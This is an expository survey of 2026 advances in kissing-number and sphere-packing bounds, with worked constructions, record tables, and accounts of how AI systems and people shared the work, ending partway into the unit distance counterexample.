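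The new vector may also have minus signs, provided each of the 78 sets contains an even number of them. Its signs still differ from those of every odd vector in at least one place. In total, 4,096 sign patterns meet this condition. Two new vectors that differ in *d* signs have inner product 8 − 16*d*/19, so they are compatible if *d* is at least 5. Cohn and Li used 1,024 compatible patterns, for a total of 11,692 spheres. The same method adds 2,048 spheres in each of dimensions 20 and 21.

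Dimensions 17 and 18 take more work. In 17 dimensions, Cohn and Li first built an odd version of the old 5,346-point configuration. The odd version has 2,048 positions where another sphere could fit, while the even version has none. Many of these positions conflict with one another, and Cohn and Li proved that at most 384 can be filled at once and showed how to fill them. (The PackingStar researchers found that the code behind the construction has 11,520 symmetries, ten times as many as Cohn and Li had thought.) In dimension 18, Cohn and Li added 256 spheres to the previous record.

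The proof needs no computer calculations, and Cohn and Li state that AI played no role in the discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol only helped proofread the paper and write code for the accompanying data. These gains are proportionally larger than PackingStar's. The record in dimension 20 rose by almost 12%, compared with about 2.4% for PackingStar's best result, in dimension 31. Cohn and Li doubt that their configurations are optimal, and think the work is valuable mainly because it shows that the Leech slices are not optimal.

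### A larger code in dimension 19

The 1,024 patterns in dimension 19 form a linear code, so multiplying any two of them coordinate by coordinate gives another pattern in the code. Ho (2026), in *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions*, dropped this requirement and found 1,280 compatible patterns, raising the bound to 11,948.

Ho divides the 4,096 patterns into 64 blocks of 64. Patterns in the same block are always compatible. The blocks fall into four groups of 16, and patterns from different groups are always compatible as well. Within a group, each block has a label of four binary digits. Two blocks can conflict only if their labels differ in exactly one digit or in all four. The blocks

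$$1000,\quad 0100,\quad 0010,\quad 0001,\quad 1111$$

are therefore safe together, because any two of these labels differ in two or three digits. Five blocks of 64 patterns in each of four groups make 1,280.

In the first version of the paper, Ho credits GPT-5.4 Pro with discovering this construction. In the revised version, Ho mentions only using ChatGPT "while exploring possible proof strategies" and revising the text, and reports having verified all the claims independently. The first statement is more specific about where the idea came from, so a language model probably deserves part of the credit for this record. Cohn and Li supplied the framework, and the supporting computation is small, with only 4,096 patterns to list.

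The revised version also explains why the trick doesn't carry over to the neighbouring dimensions. In dimension 20, the best choice of patterns is already linear. In dimension 18, this type of construction can't give more than 7,548 spheres, fewer than the 7,654 that Cohn and Li had found in another way.

### The 841st sphere in dimension 12

The record in dimension 12 was 840 from 1971 until June 2026, when *Structure of kissing arrangements in $\mathbb{R}^{12}$* (Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun, 2026) raised it to 841.

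Most of the known 840-point configurations share one construction, which splits the 12 coordinates into two halves of six. Sixty vectors use only the first half, 60 use only the second, and 720 "bridge vectors" have entries of ±1/2 in two coordinates from each half. The coordinates are matched by colouring the 15 pairs of six objects with five colours, so that the three pairs of each colour cover all six objects. A bridge vector combines any pair from the first half with a pair of the same colour from the second. This gives 15 × 3 choices of coordinates, each with 16 sign patterns.

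Takhanov and colleagues kept the bridge vectors fixed and used Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, to look for other sets of 60 vectors that fit. Every solution it found contained the 12 vectors along the coordinate axes. The other 48 had considerable freedom to move, and the researchers proved that there are infinitely many different 840-point configurations.

They used what they had learned to choose a starting point for another numerical method, which treats the points as if they repelled one another and moves them to lower the total energy. This produced 841 points with every pairwise cosine strictly below 1/2, so none of the outer spheres touch each other, as in AlphaEvolve's 593-sphere arrangement. People worked out the structure and chose the starting point, and an ordinary optimiser moved the points. Takhanov has since described the result as a deformation of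 an 840-point configuration that has an explicit formula.

### Adding spheres to PackingStar's configurations

In *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (September 2026), Takhanov and Yun applied a similar idea to PackingStar's records. In these configurations, the Leech vectors left in place touch neither the lifted vectors nor the extra points that use only the new dimensions. The lifted vectors and the extra points can therefore turn together as a rigid block, which may open a gap.

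Takhanov and Yun's program searches for the rotation and the new point at the same time. It tries to minimize the largest cosine between the new point and the existing ones while keeping the rotated block clear of the Leech vectors. At each step it replaces the curved constraints with flat approximations, solves the easier problem, and moves a short distance. If the largest cosine falls to 1/2 or below, a new sphere fits at that point. Takhanov and Yun then check whether another fits at the opposite point.

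This worked in dimensions 26 to 29. In dimension 25, they found a simpler change by varying the height *h* of the lifted points:

$$\left(\sqrt{1-h^2}\,x,\ h\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\sqrt{1-h^2}\,x,\ -h\right).$$

In the original recipe, *h* is 1/√3, about 0.577. Different vectors on the same side have cosine at most 1/4 + 3*h*²/4, so lowering *h* keeps them within the limit. Two copies of the same vector have cosine 1 − 2*h*², so *h* must be at least 1/2. At *h* = 1/2, the north and south poles also fit, because their cosines with the lifted points are ±1/2. The total becomes 196,560 + 496 + 2 = 197,058.

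This argument works for any set of vectors with pairwise cosines of at most 1/4, not just the 496 that PackingStar chose, so the same change would have added two spheres to the 2011 and 2016 records.

In dimension 31, Takhanov and Yun rotated only the seven new coordinates of the lifted vectors, which made room for four more points. In dimension 30, they had to combine both kinds of rotation.

| Dimension | PackingStar | Takhanov and Yun | Extra spheres |
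|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,056 | 197,058 | 2 |
| 26 | 198,550 | 198,552 | 2 |
| 27 | 200,044 | 200,046 | 2 |
| 28 | 204,520 | 204,522 | 2 |
| 29 | 209,496 | 209,497 | 1 |
| 30 | 220,440 | 220,442 | 2 |
| 31 | 238,350 | 238,354 | 4 |

Takhanov and Yun chose the kinds of movement, and the computer found the angles and the new points. They certify the numerical results with explicit error bounds. They do not give the computing time or mention any use of AI.

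Two of these bounds were soon surpassed by a wide margin. By late September 2026, Yang and colleagues had reached 197,580 spheres in dimension 25 and 201,567 in dimension 27. They used Qiushi Engine, an autonomous multi-agent research system from Zhejiang University, which carried out the searches, the mathematical analysis and the checking. Qiushi Engine added only one sphere to each previous record. A public repository kept by A. Kravatskiy already had 197,579 in dimension 25, and a contributor named Lindow had reached 201,566 in dimension 27. To fit the extra sphere in dimension 25, Qiushi Engine moved a whole layer of 552 points.

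### Dimensions 32 to 39

Most of the records in these dimensions use a construction that Edel, Rains and Sloane published in 1998. In 32 dimensions it has three layers:

- 131,072 vectors with every coordinate equal to ±1, from a known error-correcting code.
- 128 vectors for each set on a list of eight-coordinate sets, with ±2 in those eight coordinates and an even number of minus signs. No two sets may share more than four coordinates.
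- 1,984 vectors with two coordinates equal to ±4.

The vectors have the same length, except that the first layer is scaled in higher dimensions. With *N* sets on the list, the bound is 131,072 + 128*N* + 1,984. Each new set adds 128 spheres, so the geometric problem becomes one of finding a longer list of sets, which suits local search well.

W. Echols improved the list in *New lower bounds for constant-weight codes via seeded bit-swap tabu search* (2026). Tabu search is a local search that temporarily forbids undoing recent moves, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same solutions. Two months later, Lin made much larger gains in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39* (2026).

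| Work | Sets | Bound in dimension 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Edel, Rains and Sloane, 1998 | 1,117 | 276,032 |
| Record before Echols | 1,659 | 345,408 |
| Echols, August 2026 | 1,667 | 346,432 |
| Lysenstøen, by September 2026 | 1,671 | 346,944 |
| Yang and colleagues, September 2026 | 1,676 | 347,584 |
| Lin, October 2026 | 1,713 | 352,320 |

Lin's basic move replaces one set on the list with two others. This reached 1,696 sets and then stalled. The program then deleted a large part of the list and rebuilt it, keeping the result only if it was longer. The first successful attempt kept 622 of the 1,696 sets and rebuilt the list to 1,706 sets within three minutes. The program also passed good lists between neighbouring dimensions. All the searches together took about a day and a half on 760 processor cores and a laptop.

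The search contains no learned model, but the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed and programmed the delete-and-rebuild step, ran the searches, wrote the checking programs and drafted the paper. Lin chose the problems and dimensions, directed the work, and suggested passing lists between dimensions. A separate program then compared every pair of vectors in every configuration using exact integer arithmetic.

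The construction in dimension 38 is different. Kravatskiy had lifted each of the Leech lattice's 196,560 shortest vectors into 14 extra dimensions, using the 1,932 points of Ganzhinov's configuration as directions, for a total of 591,612 points. This leaves the original 24-dimensional slice empty. Qiushi Engine found that vectors from the lattice's second shell, the next shortest, fit there without coming too close to the lifted points, and it added 144 opposite pairs of them.

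The autonomous system had found that pairs could be added, but a very simple search would have added far more of them. There are 8,386,560 candidate pairs, and Claude proved for Lin's paper that each conflicts with exactly 11,178 others. Adding compatible pairs until none are left therefore always yields at least 751. A randomised version of this procedure finds about 5,300, and Lin's local search found 6,855, which raised the bound to 605,322.

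### The antipodal block lift

Above dimension 48, the starting point is the lattice P₄₈ₚ, which has 52,416,000 shortest vectors. In *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*, Kamenetsky (2026) adds points to this lattice with the antipodal block lift of Yang and colleagues.

Take a kissing configuration *Y* in the *k* new dimensions that contains *t* pairs of opposite points, ±*u*₁, …, ±*u*ₜ. For each pair, choose a set *B*ᵢ of vectors from the base configuration with pairwise cosines of at most 1/3, and put no vector in two sets. Then replace every *x* in *B*ᵢ with

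$$\left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x,\ \tfrac12u_i\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x,\ -\tfrac12u_i\right),$$

and add all the points of *Y*, with zeros in the original coordinates. The cosines stay within the limit:

- Two copies of the same vector have cosine 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.
- Copies of different vectors from the same set have at most (3/4)(1/3) + 1/4 = 1/2.
- Copies of vectors from different sets have at most (3/4)(1/2) + (1/4)(1/2) = 1/2.
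- A lifted point and a point of *Y* have at most 1/2, because the lifted point has length only 1/2 in the new dimensions.
- A lifted point and a base vector left in place have at most √3/4, about 0.43.

Each replacement adds one point, so the total is the size of the base configuration plus the sizes of all the sets and of *Y*. With the Leech lattice, one new dimension and PackingStar's 496 vectors, the construction gives Takhanov and Yun's configuration of 197,058 points.

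The limit of 1/3 suits P₄₈ₚ because the cosines between its shortest vectors are all multiples of 1/6. The original lifting recipe's limit of 1/4 would rule out every pair with cosine 1/3.

Kamenetsky used local search to enlarge the best known set from 7,077 opposite pairs to 7,193. In dimension 49, one such set gives the bound 52,416,000 + 14,386 + 2 = 52,430,388. Higher dimensions need many sets, which the program makes by applying the lattice's symmetries to the first one. These copies partly overlap, and each vector counts only once, so another local search selects copies to minimize overlap. The 577 copies needed in dimension 61 contain 92% as many distinct vectors as they would if none overlapped.

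The new points must come in opposite pairs, so dimension 60 uses an older 756-sphere arrangement in its 12 extra dimensions instead of the 841-sphere record. Dimension 59 uses a 604-sphere arrangement. The gains over the previous records range from 232 spheres in dimension 49 to 159,220 in dimension 61.

Kamenetsky chose the problem, the overall approach and the experiments. Arena.ai's Agent Mode, an AI agent, wrote and ran the code and prepared the manuscript, and Kamenetsky checked the verification program. As in Lin's work, the search itself was conventional.

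### The records in late 2026

Cohn's *Table of kissing number bounds* (2024) covers dimensions 1 to 48, and he keeps a newer version online. Lin's paper improves on the values that the online table listed on 22 October 2026 for dimensions 33 to 39, except in dimension 36, where hundreds of Lin's searches failed to beat 484,760.

By mid-October, configurations in public code repositories had also improved on Cohn and Li's bounds in dimensions 18 and 21 and Ho's in dimension 19. The following table lists the largest lower bounds published up to early November 2026. New configurations appear so often that some of these bounds may already be out of date, especially in dimensions 26 and 28 to 31, where the figures date from September.

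| Dimension | Lower bound | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | Ganzhinov |
| 11 | 604 | agents on EinsteinArena |
| 12 | 841 | Takhanov and colleagues |
| 13 | 1,154 | Zinoviev and Ericson, 1999 |
| 14 | 1,932 | Ganzhinov |
| 15 | 2,564 | Leech and Sloane, 1971 |
| 16 | 4,320 | Barnes and Wall, 1959 |
| 17 | 5,730 | Cohn and Li |
| 18 | 8,358 | public repository |
| 19 | 12,460 | public repository |
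| 20 | 19,448 | Cohn and Li |
| 21 | 31,560 | public repository |
| 22 | 49,896 | Leech, 1967 |
| 23 | 93,150 | Leech, 1967 |
| 24 | 196,560 (exact) | Leech, 1967 |
| 25 | 197,580 | Yang and colleagues |
| 26 | 198,552 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 27 | 201,567 | Yang and colleagues |
| 28 | 204,522 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 29 | 209,497 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 30 | 220,442 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 31 | 238,354 | Takhanov and Yun |
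| 32 | 352,320 | Lin |
| 33 | 370,240 | Lin |
| 34 | 390,980 | Lin |
| 35 | 415,308 | Lin |
| 36 | 484,760 | Yang and colleagues |
| 37 | 499,816 | Lin |
| 38 | 605,322 | Lin |
| 39 | 768,916 | Lin |
| 49 to 61 | 52,430,388 to 60,057,914 | Kamenetsky |

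## Upper bounds: searching for proofs that no better packing exists

An upper bound must hold for every possible arrangement, but its proof can be very short. The proof is often a single function with the right properties, and a computer can search for one.

One AI system slightly lowered the upper bounds on sphere packing in twelve small dimensions, after computing for days on each candidate. A language model from OpenAI proved a theorem that improved the bounds in very high dimensions, the first improvement of its kind since 1978.

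### Ruling out a seventh penny

Delsarte's method, which also gave PackingStar's restricted optimality theorems, uses a function of the angle between two points. For pennies around a central penny, this one works:

$$F(\theta)=3+6\cos\theta+5\cos2\theta+3\cos3\theta+\cos4\theta .$$

If *N* pennies touch the central one in directions θ₁, …, θ_N, we can add up *F*(θᵢ − θⱼ) over all ordered pairs, including each penny paired with itself.

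The total is at least 3*N*². The constant 3 contributes exactly that much, and the cosine terms can't reduce it, because for every *k*

$$\sum_{i,j}\cos k(\theta_i-\theta_j)=\Bigl(\sum_i\cos k\theta_i\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_i\sin k\theta_i\Bigr)^2\ge 0 .$$

The total is also at most 18*N*. To see this, write *t* for cos θ and factorise:

$$F=8\,(t+1)\left(t+\tfrac12\right)^2\left(t-\tfrac12\right).$$

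Two different pennies have *t* ≤ 1/2, which makes the last factor zero or negative. The other factors are never negative, so the product is never positive. Only the *N* pairs of a penny with itself can add a positive amount, and each adds 3 + 6 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 18. So 3*N*² ≤ 18*N*, and *N* is at most 6.

The whole certificate is the five numbers 3, 6, 5, 3 and 1. *F* is zero at −1, −1/2 and 1/2, the cosines that occur in the six-penny arrangement. It must be zero there because six pennies make both estimates equal to 108, so no term can be negative.

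In the search for such a function, the unknowns are its coefficients. They must not be negative, and *F* must not be positive at any angle from 60° to 180°. If the constant term is fixed at 1, the bound is the sum of the coefficients. These conditions are all linear, so the search is a linear program, which standard software solves well.

The sphere packing problem is to find the largest share of space that equal spheres can fill. Coins in a honeycomb pattern cover about 90.7% of the plane, and spheres stacked like a grocer's oranges fill about 74% of three-dimensional space (Murtagh, 2026, *OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps your texts from turning to gibberish*); both packings are optimal.

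In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published a version of Delsarte's method for this problem. Take spheres of diameter 1, so that their centres are at least 1 apart, and choose a function *f* of position. Its Fourier transform, written *f̂*, gives the amount of each wave that *f* contains, and it takes over the role of the coefficients. If *f̂* is never negative, and *f* is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, then

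$$\text{density}\le V_n\,\frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)},$$

where *Vₙ* is the volume of one sphere.

On a line, the "spheres" are intervals of length 1. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 − |*x*| between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. Then *f*(0) = 1, and *f̂*(0), the area under this triangle, is also 1. This gives the obvious bound that intervals can't cover more than the whole line. Maryna Viazovska found a far more complicated function that gives the exact answer in eight dimensions, and she and four colleagues then found one for 24. According to *Linear Programming Bounds for Fibered Sphere Packings* (2026), the packing problem is still open in every other dimension above three.

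### From pairs to triples

Linear programming bounds use only the distances between pairs of centres, which loses too much information in most dimensions. *Three-point bounds for sphere packing* (Cohn, de Laat and Salmon, 2022) added a second function, *f*₃(*x*, *y*), which depends on the positions of two centres relative to a third.

This function has to satisfy a positivity condition. For any finite set of positions and any weights *c*,

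$$\sum_{x,y} c_x c_y f_3(x,y)\ge 0 .$$

For any centre in the packing, we sum *f*₃ over all pairs of centres within some distance *R* of it, including the centre itself. This sum is at least zero. A second requirement makes *f*₃ zero or negative whenever the three centres are all different, so dropping those terms cannot make the sum smaller. The remaining terms involve at most two different centres, so we can add them to the usual argument about pairs. The pair function *f* can then be positive at some distances where it previously could not be, as long as the *f*₃ terms offset this. The bound becomes *Vₙ*(*f*(0) + *f*₃(0, 0)), with *f* scaled so that *f̂*(0) = 1.

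Because *f*₃ has two inputs, a computer builds it from products *bᵢ*(*x*)*bⱼ*(*y*) of simpler functions, with a coefficient for every combination of *i* and *j*. These coefficients form a square matrix, and the positivity condition holds if this matrix is positive semidefinite, like a Gram matrix. Nonnegative coefficients alone are not enough. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has only positive entries, but the weights 1 and −1 give the weighted sum 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −2.

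Requiring *f*₃ to be zero or negative for separate centres introduces more matrices. A standard way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares, and such a sum also corresponds to a positive semidefinite matrix. Optimising over such matrices is called semidefinite programming, which generalises linear programming and takes much more computation.

Without the limit *R*, the polynomial-based functions that work well for pairs cannot satisfy both requirements unless *f*₃ is zero everywhere. The positivity condition makes *f*₃ a sum of terms *q*(*x*)*q*(*y*), up to a positive factor. Far enough out along a line, each *q* keeps one sign, so *f*₃ is positive there even for centres that are far apart. Cohn and colleagues found that the best *R* was surprisingly small, which suggests that triples matter mainly at short range.

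Their results improved the upper bounds in dimensions 4 to 7 and 9 to 16. In dimensions 12 and 16, the new bound is lower than any bound the linear program can give, which showed that no packing can reach the linear programming bound. *Epi* (2026) reports that an AI research agent called Épi extended this conclusion to dimensions 10 and 11 by finding stronger limits on how low the linear program's bound can go.

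### The SDP game

The three-point theorem leaves the choice of functions open. Each choice leads to a different semidefinite program (SDP), whose solution gives a valid upper bound, though not necessarily a good one. Tutunov, Maraval and colleagues at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab and University College London turned this choice into a one-player game in *Model-Based and Sample-Efficient AI-Assisted Math Discovery in Sphere Packing* (2025).

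In each round, the player makes two kinds of choice and then sees the resulting bound:

1. It picks two distances, the minimum distance *r* between centres and the limit *R*. Bayesian optimisation guides this choice. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the bound for an untried pair of distances and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The next pair is one that looks either promising or informative.
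2. It assembles the polynomial part of the program from seven building blocks, multiplying some together and listing the products one after another, like words in a sentence. Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search PackingStar uses in a preliminary stage, explores the possible sentences.
3. An ordinary solver works out the program's best bound, and the result updates both searches.

Every sentence is legal because it is made from seven building blocks that are nonnegative wherever the theorem's condition applies. For example, |*x* − *y*|² − *r*² can't be negative when *x* and *y* are different centres in a packing, and (*R*² − |*x*|²)(*R*² − |*y*|²) can't be negative when both centres are within the limit. Products of the blocks are nonnegative too, so every program the player makes is valid, though it may be weak.

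The new bounds are lower in twelve dimensions, including these:

| Dimension | Densest known packing | Linear programming | Three-point, 2022 | SDP game, 2025 | Reduction since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61685 | 0.64771 | 0.63610733 | 0.63610277 | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 0.46526 | 0.52498 | 0.51264513 | 0.51226450 | 0.07% |
| 7 | 0.29530 | 0.32746 | 0.32114711 | 0.32111475 | 0.01% |
| 9 | 0.14577 | 0.19456 | 0.19112042 | 0.19099063 | 0.07% |
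| 12 | 0.04945 | 0.08378 | 0.07971177 | 0.07970660 | 0.006% |
| 14 | 0.02162 | 0.04637 | 0.04506122 | 0.04501031 | 0.11% |
| 16 | 0.01471 | 0.02520 | 0.02499441 | 0.02492121 | 0.29% |

Even the largest of these reductions, in dimension 16, closes only 0.7% of the gap between the upper bound and the best packing. People worked out the change from pairs to triples, which lowered the bound in dimension 12 by almost 5%, hundreds of times as much as the search did.

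Tutunov and colleagues stress that 80–85% of the polynomial products in their programs do not occur in earlier ones. This shows that the search tried new products, but not that each one helped. They also point out that they varied both distances, whereas earlier work fixed *r* at 1. In principle only the ratio of *R* to *r* matters, because enlarging a packing doesn't change its density, but varying both can still help in practice because the computer is limited to polynomials of limited degree.

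It's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the learned search. Cohn and colleagues had already written that additional optimisation might improve their bounds in low dimensions, and Tutunov and colleagues don't report comparing their method with a random or grid search given the same computing time. They also don't describe a separate rigorous check of the solver's output, whereas Cohn and colleagues do for their bounds. The solver works with about 617 digits, so the numbers are probably right, but they satisfy the equations only approximately.

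In eight dimensions, where the optimal packing density is known to be 0.2536695079, the method reached an upper bound of 0.2536695134. This is less encouraging than it looks, because bounds that consider only pairs of spheres already give the exact answer in that dimension. The paper lists the linear programming bound there as 0.2536670, which must be a misprint, since an upper bound can't be below the true value.

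People supplied the three-point theorem, the seven building blocks, the rules for combining them, the solver, and a limit on the polynomials' degree. The system chose the two distances and the products.

The main difference from PackingStar is the time each attempt takes. PackingStar gets its score by counting the rows of a finished table of cosines, while a single SDP may take days to solve. Raising the degree limit from 10 to 20 expands the basis that Tutunov and colleagues use from 161 polynomials to 946, which gives a matrix with about 35 times as many entries. At two days per attempt, the million samples that FunSearch drew would take one machine about 5,500 years. Methods that learn from huge numbers of failures are therefore not feasible, and it makes sense to spend more effort on choosing each candidate.

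### OpenAI's bound in high dimensions

In 1978 Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein proved that the density of any sphere packing in *n* dimensions is at most

$$2^{-(0.59905576\ldots+o(1))\,n},$$

where *o*(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as *n* grows. Later work, such as that of Cohn and Zhao in 2014, improved this by a constant factor but left the exponent alone. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a proof by an internal version of its model Astra that raises the exponent to 0.6044.

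If we ignore the *o*(1) terms, the new bound is half the old one in 187 dimensions and about 1/41 of it in 1,000. It is still far above the density of the best packings known, which falls roughly as 2⁻ⁿ. The gap between the bound's exponent and that of the packings has shrunk by a little over 1%.

The proof, in OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* (2026), uses the Cohn–Elkies linear program. The problem comes down to a single radius. Suppose that *f* and *f̂* have the same value at the origin, that *f̂* is never negative, and that *f* is negative beyond radius *c*√*n*. After rescaling, the density bound is about

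$$\left(\frac{c\sqrt{2\pi e}}{2}\right)^{n}\approx(2.066\,c)^n .$$

A smaller *c* gives a better bound. The 1978 exponent corresponds to *c* ≈ 0.3195, and the new proof brings *c* as close as you like to 1/π ≈ 0.3183.

The proof starts from the Gaussian, or bell curve, *e*^(−π|*x*|²), which is its own Fourier transform. Changing the curve directly would change its transform in complicated ways, so the proof uses the Mellin transform, which describes a function by how it behaves under stretching instead of by the waves it contains. Taking the Fourier transform then amounts to swapping each frequency *t* with −*t*, apart from a known factor. Multiplying the Gaussian's Mellin transform by anything that is the same at *t* and −*t* therefore gives another function that is its own Fourier transform. A suitable multiplier reduces the critical radius from about 0.399√*n* for the plain Gaussian to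 nearly 0.318√*n*. Polynomial factors supply the required signs.

OpenAI's paper also proves that this linear program cannot improve the exponent further. From any admissible function, one can construct another, *g*, that integrates to zero over all space and is never negative outside the critical radius. The negative part of *g* therefore lies inside that radius and makes up half of the integral of |*g*|. But if *c* is below 1/π, only an exponentially small share of that integral can come from inside the radius, which is a contradiction. Any further improvement to the exponent will need a different method, perhaps one that uses triples.

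The same model improved the exponents in the upper bounds on the size of spherical codes, for every fixed limit on the cosine between 0 and 1. The limit for kissing numbers is 1/2, so their high-dimensional upper bound improved too. Earlier proofs of this kind effectively associate one vector with each point of the code, whereas the new proof associates a subspace with each point, and the bound is divided by that subspace's dimension.

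#### How it was checked, and what the model started from

According to OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalised each argument for the proof checker Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a machine can check these proofs again. Lean verifies that the formal theorem follows from its assumptions, so readers only have to check that the theorem states the intended result. Other researchers soon used the new exponent. *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound on the Sphere Packing Density* (2026) builds functions that match it for a closely related problem.

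OpenAI says finding all ten solutions it announced cost about $2,000 in tokens, not including model training or failed attempts. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company tried other major problems without success (quoted in the newsletter thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*), but OpenAI didn't say how many (Willison, 2026). The announcement also doesn't describe the prompts.

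Much of what the model used was already in the literature. The linear program was more than 20 years old, and in 2020 Afkhami-Jeddi, Cohn and three colleagues had conjectured the exact rate that the model proved. Miller (2026) writes in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that a 2016 paper, which Miller wrote with a collaborator, had already applied the Mellin transform to Cohn–Elkies functions, and that OpenAI did not cite it.

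Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports Miller's complaint that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised his research. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and planned small updates to the paper. flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a critical blog post, says the paper cites the 2016 work once, for a preliminary step. Miller's complaint is about credit, and he calls himself "deeply impressed" by the result. Neither the 2016 paper nor the 2020 conjecture had proved the new exponent.

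### Why the small-dimensional tables stay the same

For any exponent below 0.6044, the bound holds from some dimension onwards, but the theorem does not specify that dimension. Without the *o*(1) term, the formula can be false as an upper bound for small *n*. In 12 dimensions, it gives 2^(−0.6044 × 12), or about 0.0066, but a known packing has density 0.0495.

If we write each linear programming bound in the table above as 2^(−*an*), where *n* is the dimension, then *a* is about 0.26 in dimension 9, 0.30 in dimension 12 and 0.33 in dimension 16. These values are far below 0.6044, which *a* approaches as the dimension grows.

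More importantly, the new theorem describes how the linear programming bound behaves as the dimension grows, and people can already compute that bound numerically in small dimensions. The proof leaves the bound in dimension 12 at 0.08378, and the three-point bound is lower anyway. The construction doesn't provide useful functions for small dimensions either. It depends on a small number ε, and one of its ingredients involves stretching by a factor of *e* raised to a power of about 2/(*n*ε³). In dimension 12, with ε = 0.01, that power is about 167,000. The new exponents for spherical codes are also asymptotic, so they don't change upper bounds such as 868 for the kissing number in dimension 11.

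*Improved lattice-packing bounds in small dimensions* (2026) adjusts the Cohn–Elkies program for packings whose centres form a lattice. A lattice can't have too many short vectors, so the program's auxiliary function is allowed to be positive over a short range beyond the minimum distance. GPT-6 Astra did the numerical exploration. The new bounds are tighter than the 2022 three-point bounds in dimensions 11 to 16, but they apply only to lattices. The advantage shrinks as the dimension grows, and in sufficiently high dimensions the adjusted program is equivalent to the original.

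## Reasoning models that build the object without a dedicated search system

Ten weeks before the sphere packing bound, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Paul Erdős's best-known conjectures, about distances between points in the plane. The model received a statement of the problem and answered with a construction and a proof, without a game to play, a starting program to improve or an evaluator to score its attempts along the way. Later in 2026, language models also helped find individual objects that set records: elliptic curves with many independent solutions, and a graph with one more edge than the previous best.

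### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. A row of points spaced 1 unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

Rescaling the grid can give more pairs of points at distance 1. A 5 × 5 grid has 40 such pairs, but it has 48 pairs a knight's move apart, at distance √5. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √5, those 48 pairs are at distance 1. In a large grid, a point far from the edge has 4 neighbours at distance 1, 8 at distance √5, 16 at √65 and 32 at √1105.

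The numbers under the square roots are products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 (65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17). Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours. To see why, write the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*. Each of these primes is then the product of a number and its mirror image, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin:

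$$(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i,\qquad (2+i)(3-2i)=8-i.$$

The other 14 points at that distance are reflections and quarter turns of these two.

With *t* primes, the number of neighbours grows like 2ᵗ. But the grid has to be large enough to contain such long distances, and the product of the primes grows much faster than 2ᵗ. Erdős's grids therefore have about

$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

unit distances, where *c* is a positive constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, though extremely slowly.

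Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, every sufficiently large set of *n* points has fewer than *n*^(1+δ) unit distances. He offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The best upper bound, about *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984.

### Fixing the primes and changing the number system

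OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* describes the counterexample. The construction keeps the primes fixed and replaces the complex whole numbers with larger number systems, in which the same primes have more factors.

Dividing a factor by its mirror image gives a complex number of length exactly 1, for example

$$\frac{4+i}{4-i}=\frac{15+8i}{17}.$$

Adding such a number to a point moves the point by distance 1. The aim is to find many of these unit numbers with the same denominator, and a set of points where adding any of them to most points gives another point in the set.

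Among the complex whole numbers, 17 has only one pair of factors, 4 + *i* and 4 − *i*. If we also allow √2, then 17 = (5 + 2√2)(5 − 2√2), and both factors split again. The first becomes

$$5+2\sqrt2=(1+\sqrt2+\sqrt2\,i)(1+\sqrt2-\sqrt2\,i),$$

and the second splits in the same way with −√2 in place of √2. Now there are two pairs to choose from. Dividing the first factor above by its mirror image gives

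$$\frac{(-3+8\sqrt2)+(12+2\sqrt2)\,i}{17},$$

which also has length 1 and denominator 17.

Number systems like this are called number fields. The degree *f* of a real number field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, so the field of numbers *a* + *b*√2 has degree 2. In a suitable field of degree *f*, with *i* added, each of the *t* primes splits into *f* pairs. That allows 2^(*tf*) combinations, and the denominator does not depend on *f*.

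These numbers do not form a neat grid in the plane, because they crowd together. For example, 29√2 − 41 is only about 0.012. But replacing √2 with −√2 turns it into about −82. Every number in a field of degree *f* has *f* such versions, and they can't all be tiny unless the number is zero. The proof uses them as follows:

1. Treat the *f* versions of each number as the coordinates of one point in a higher-dimensional space. There the points do form a grid.
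2. Keep only the points whose coordinates all lie within a disc of radius *R*. There are finitely many of them.
3. Add the unit numbers. They have length 1 in every version, so each coordinate moves by exactly 1. Some points leave the disc, but a large *R* keeps the loss per coordinate small.
4. Keep the first coordinate and discard the others. No two points merge, and any two that differ by a unit number are at distance 1 in the plane.

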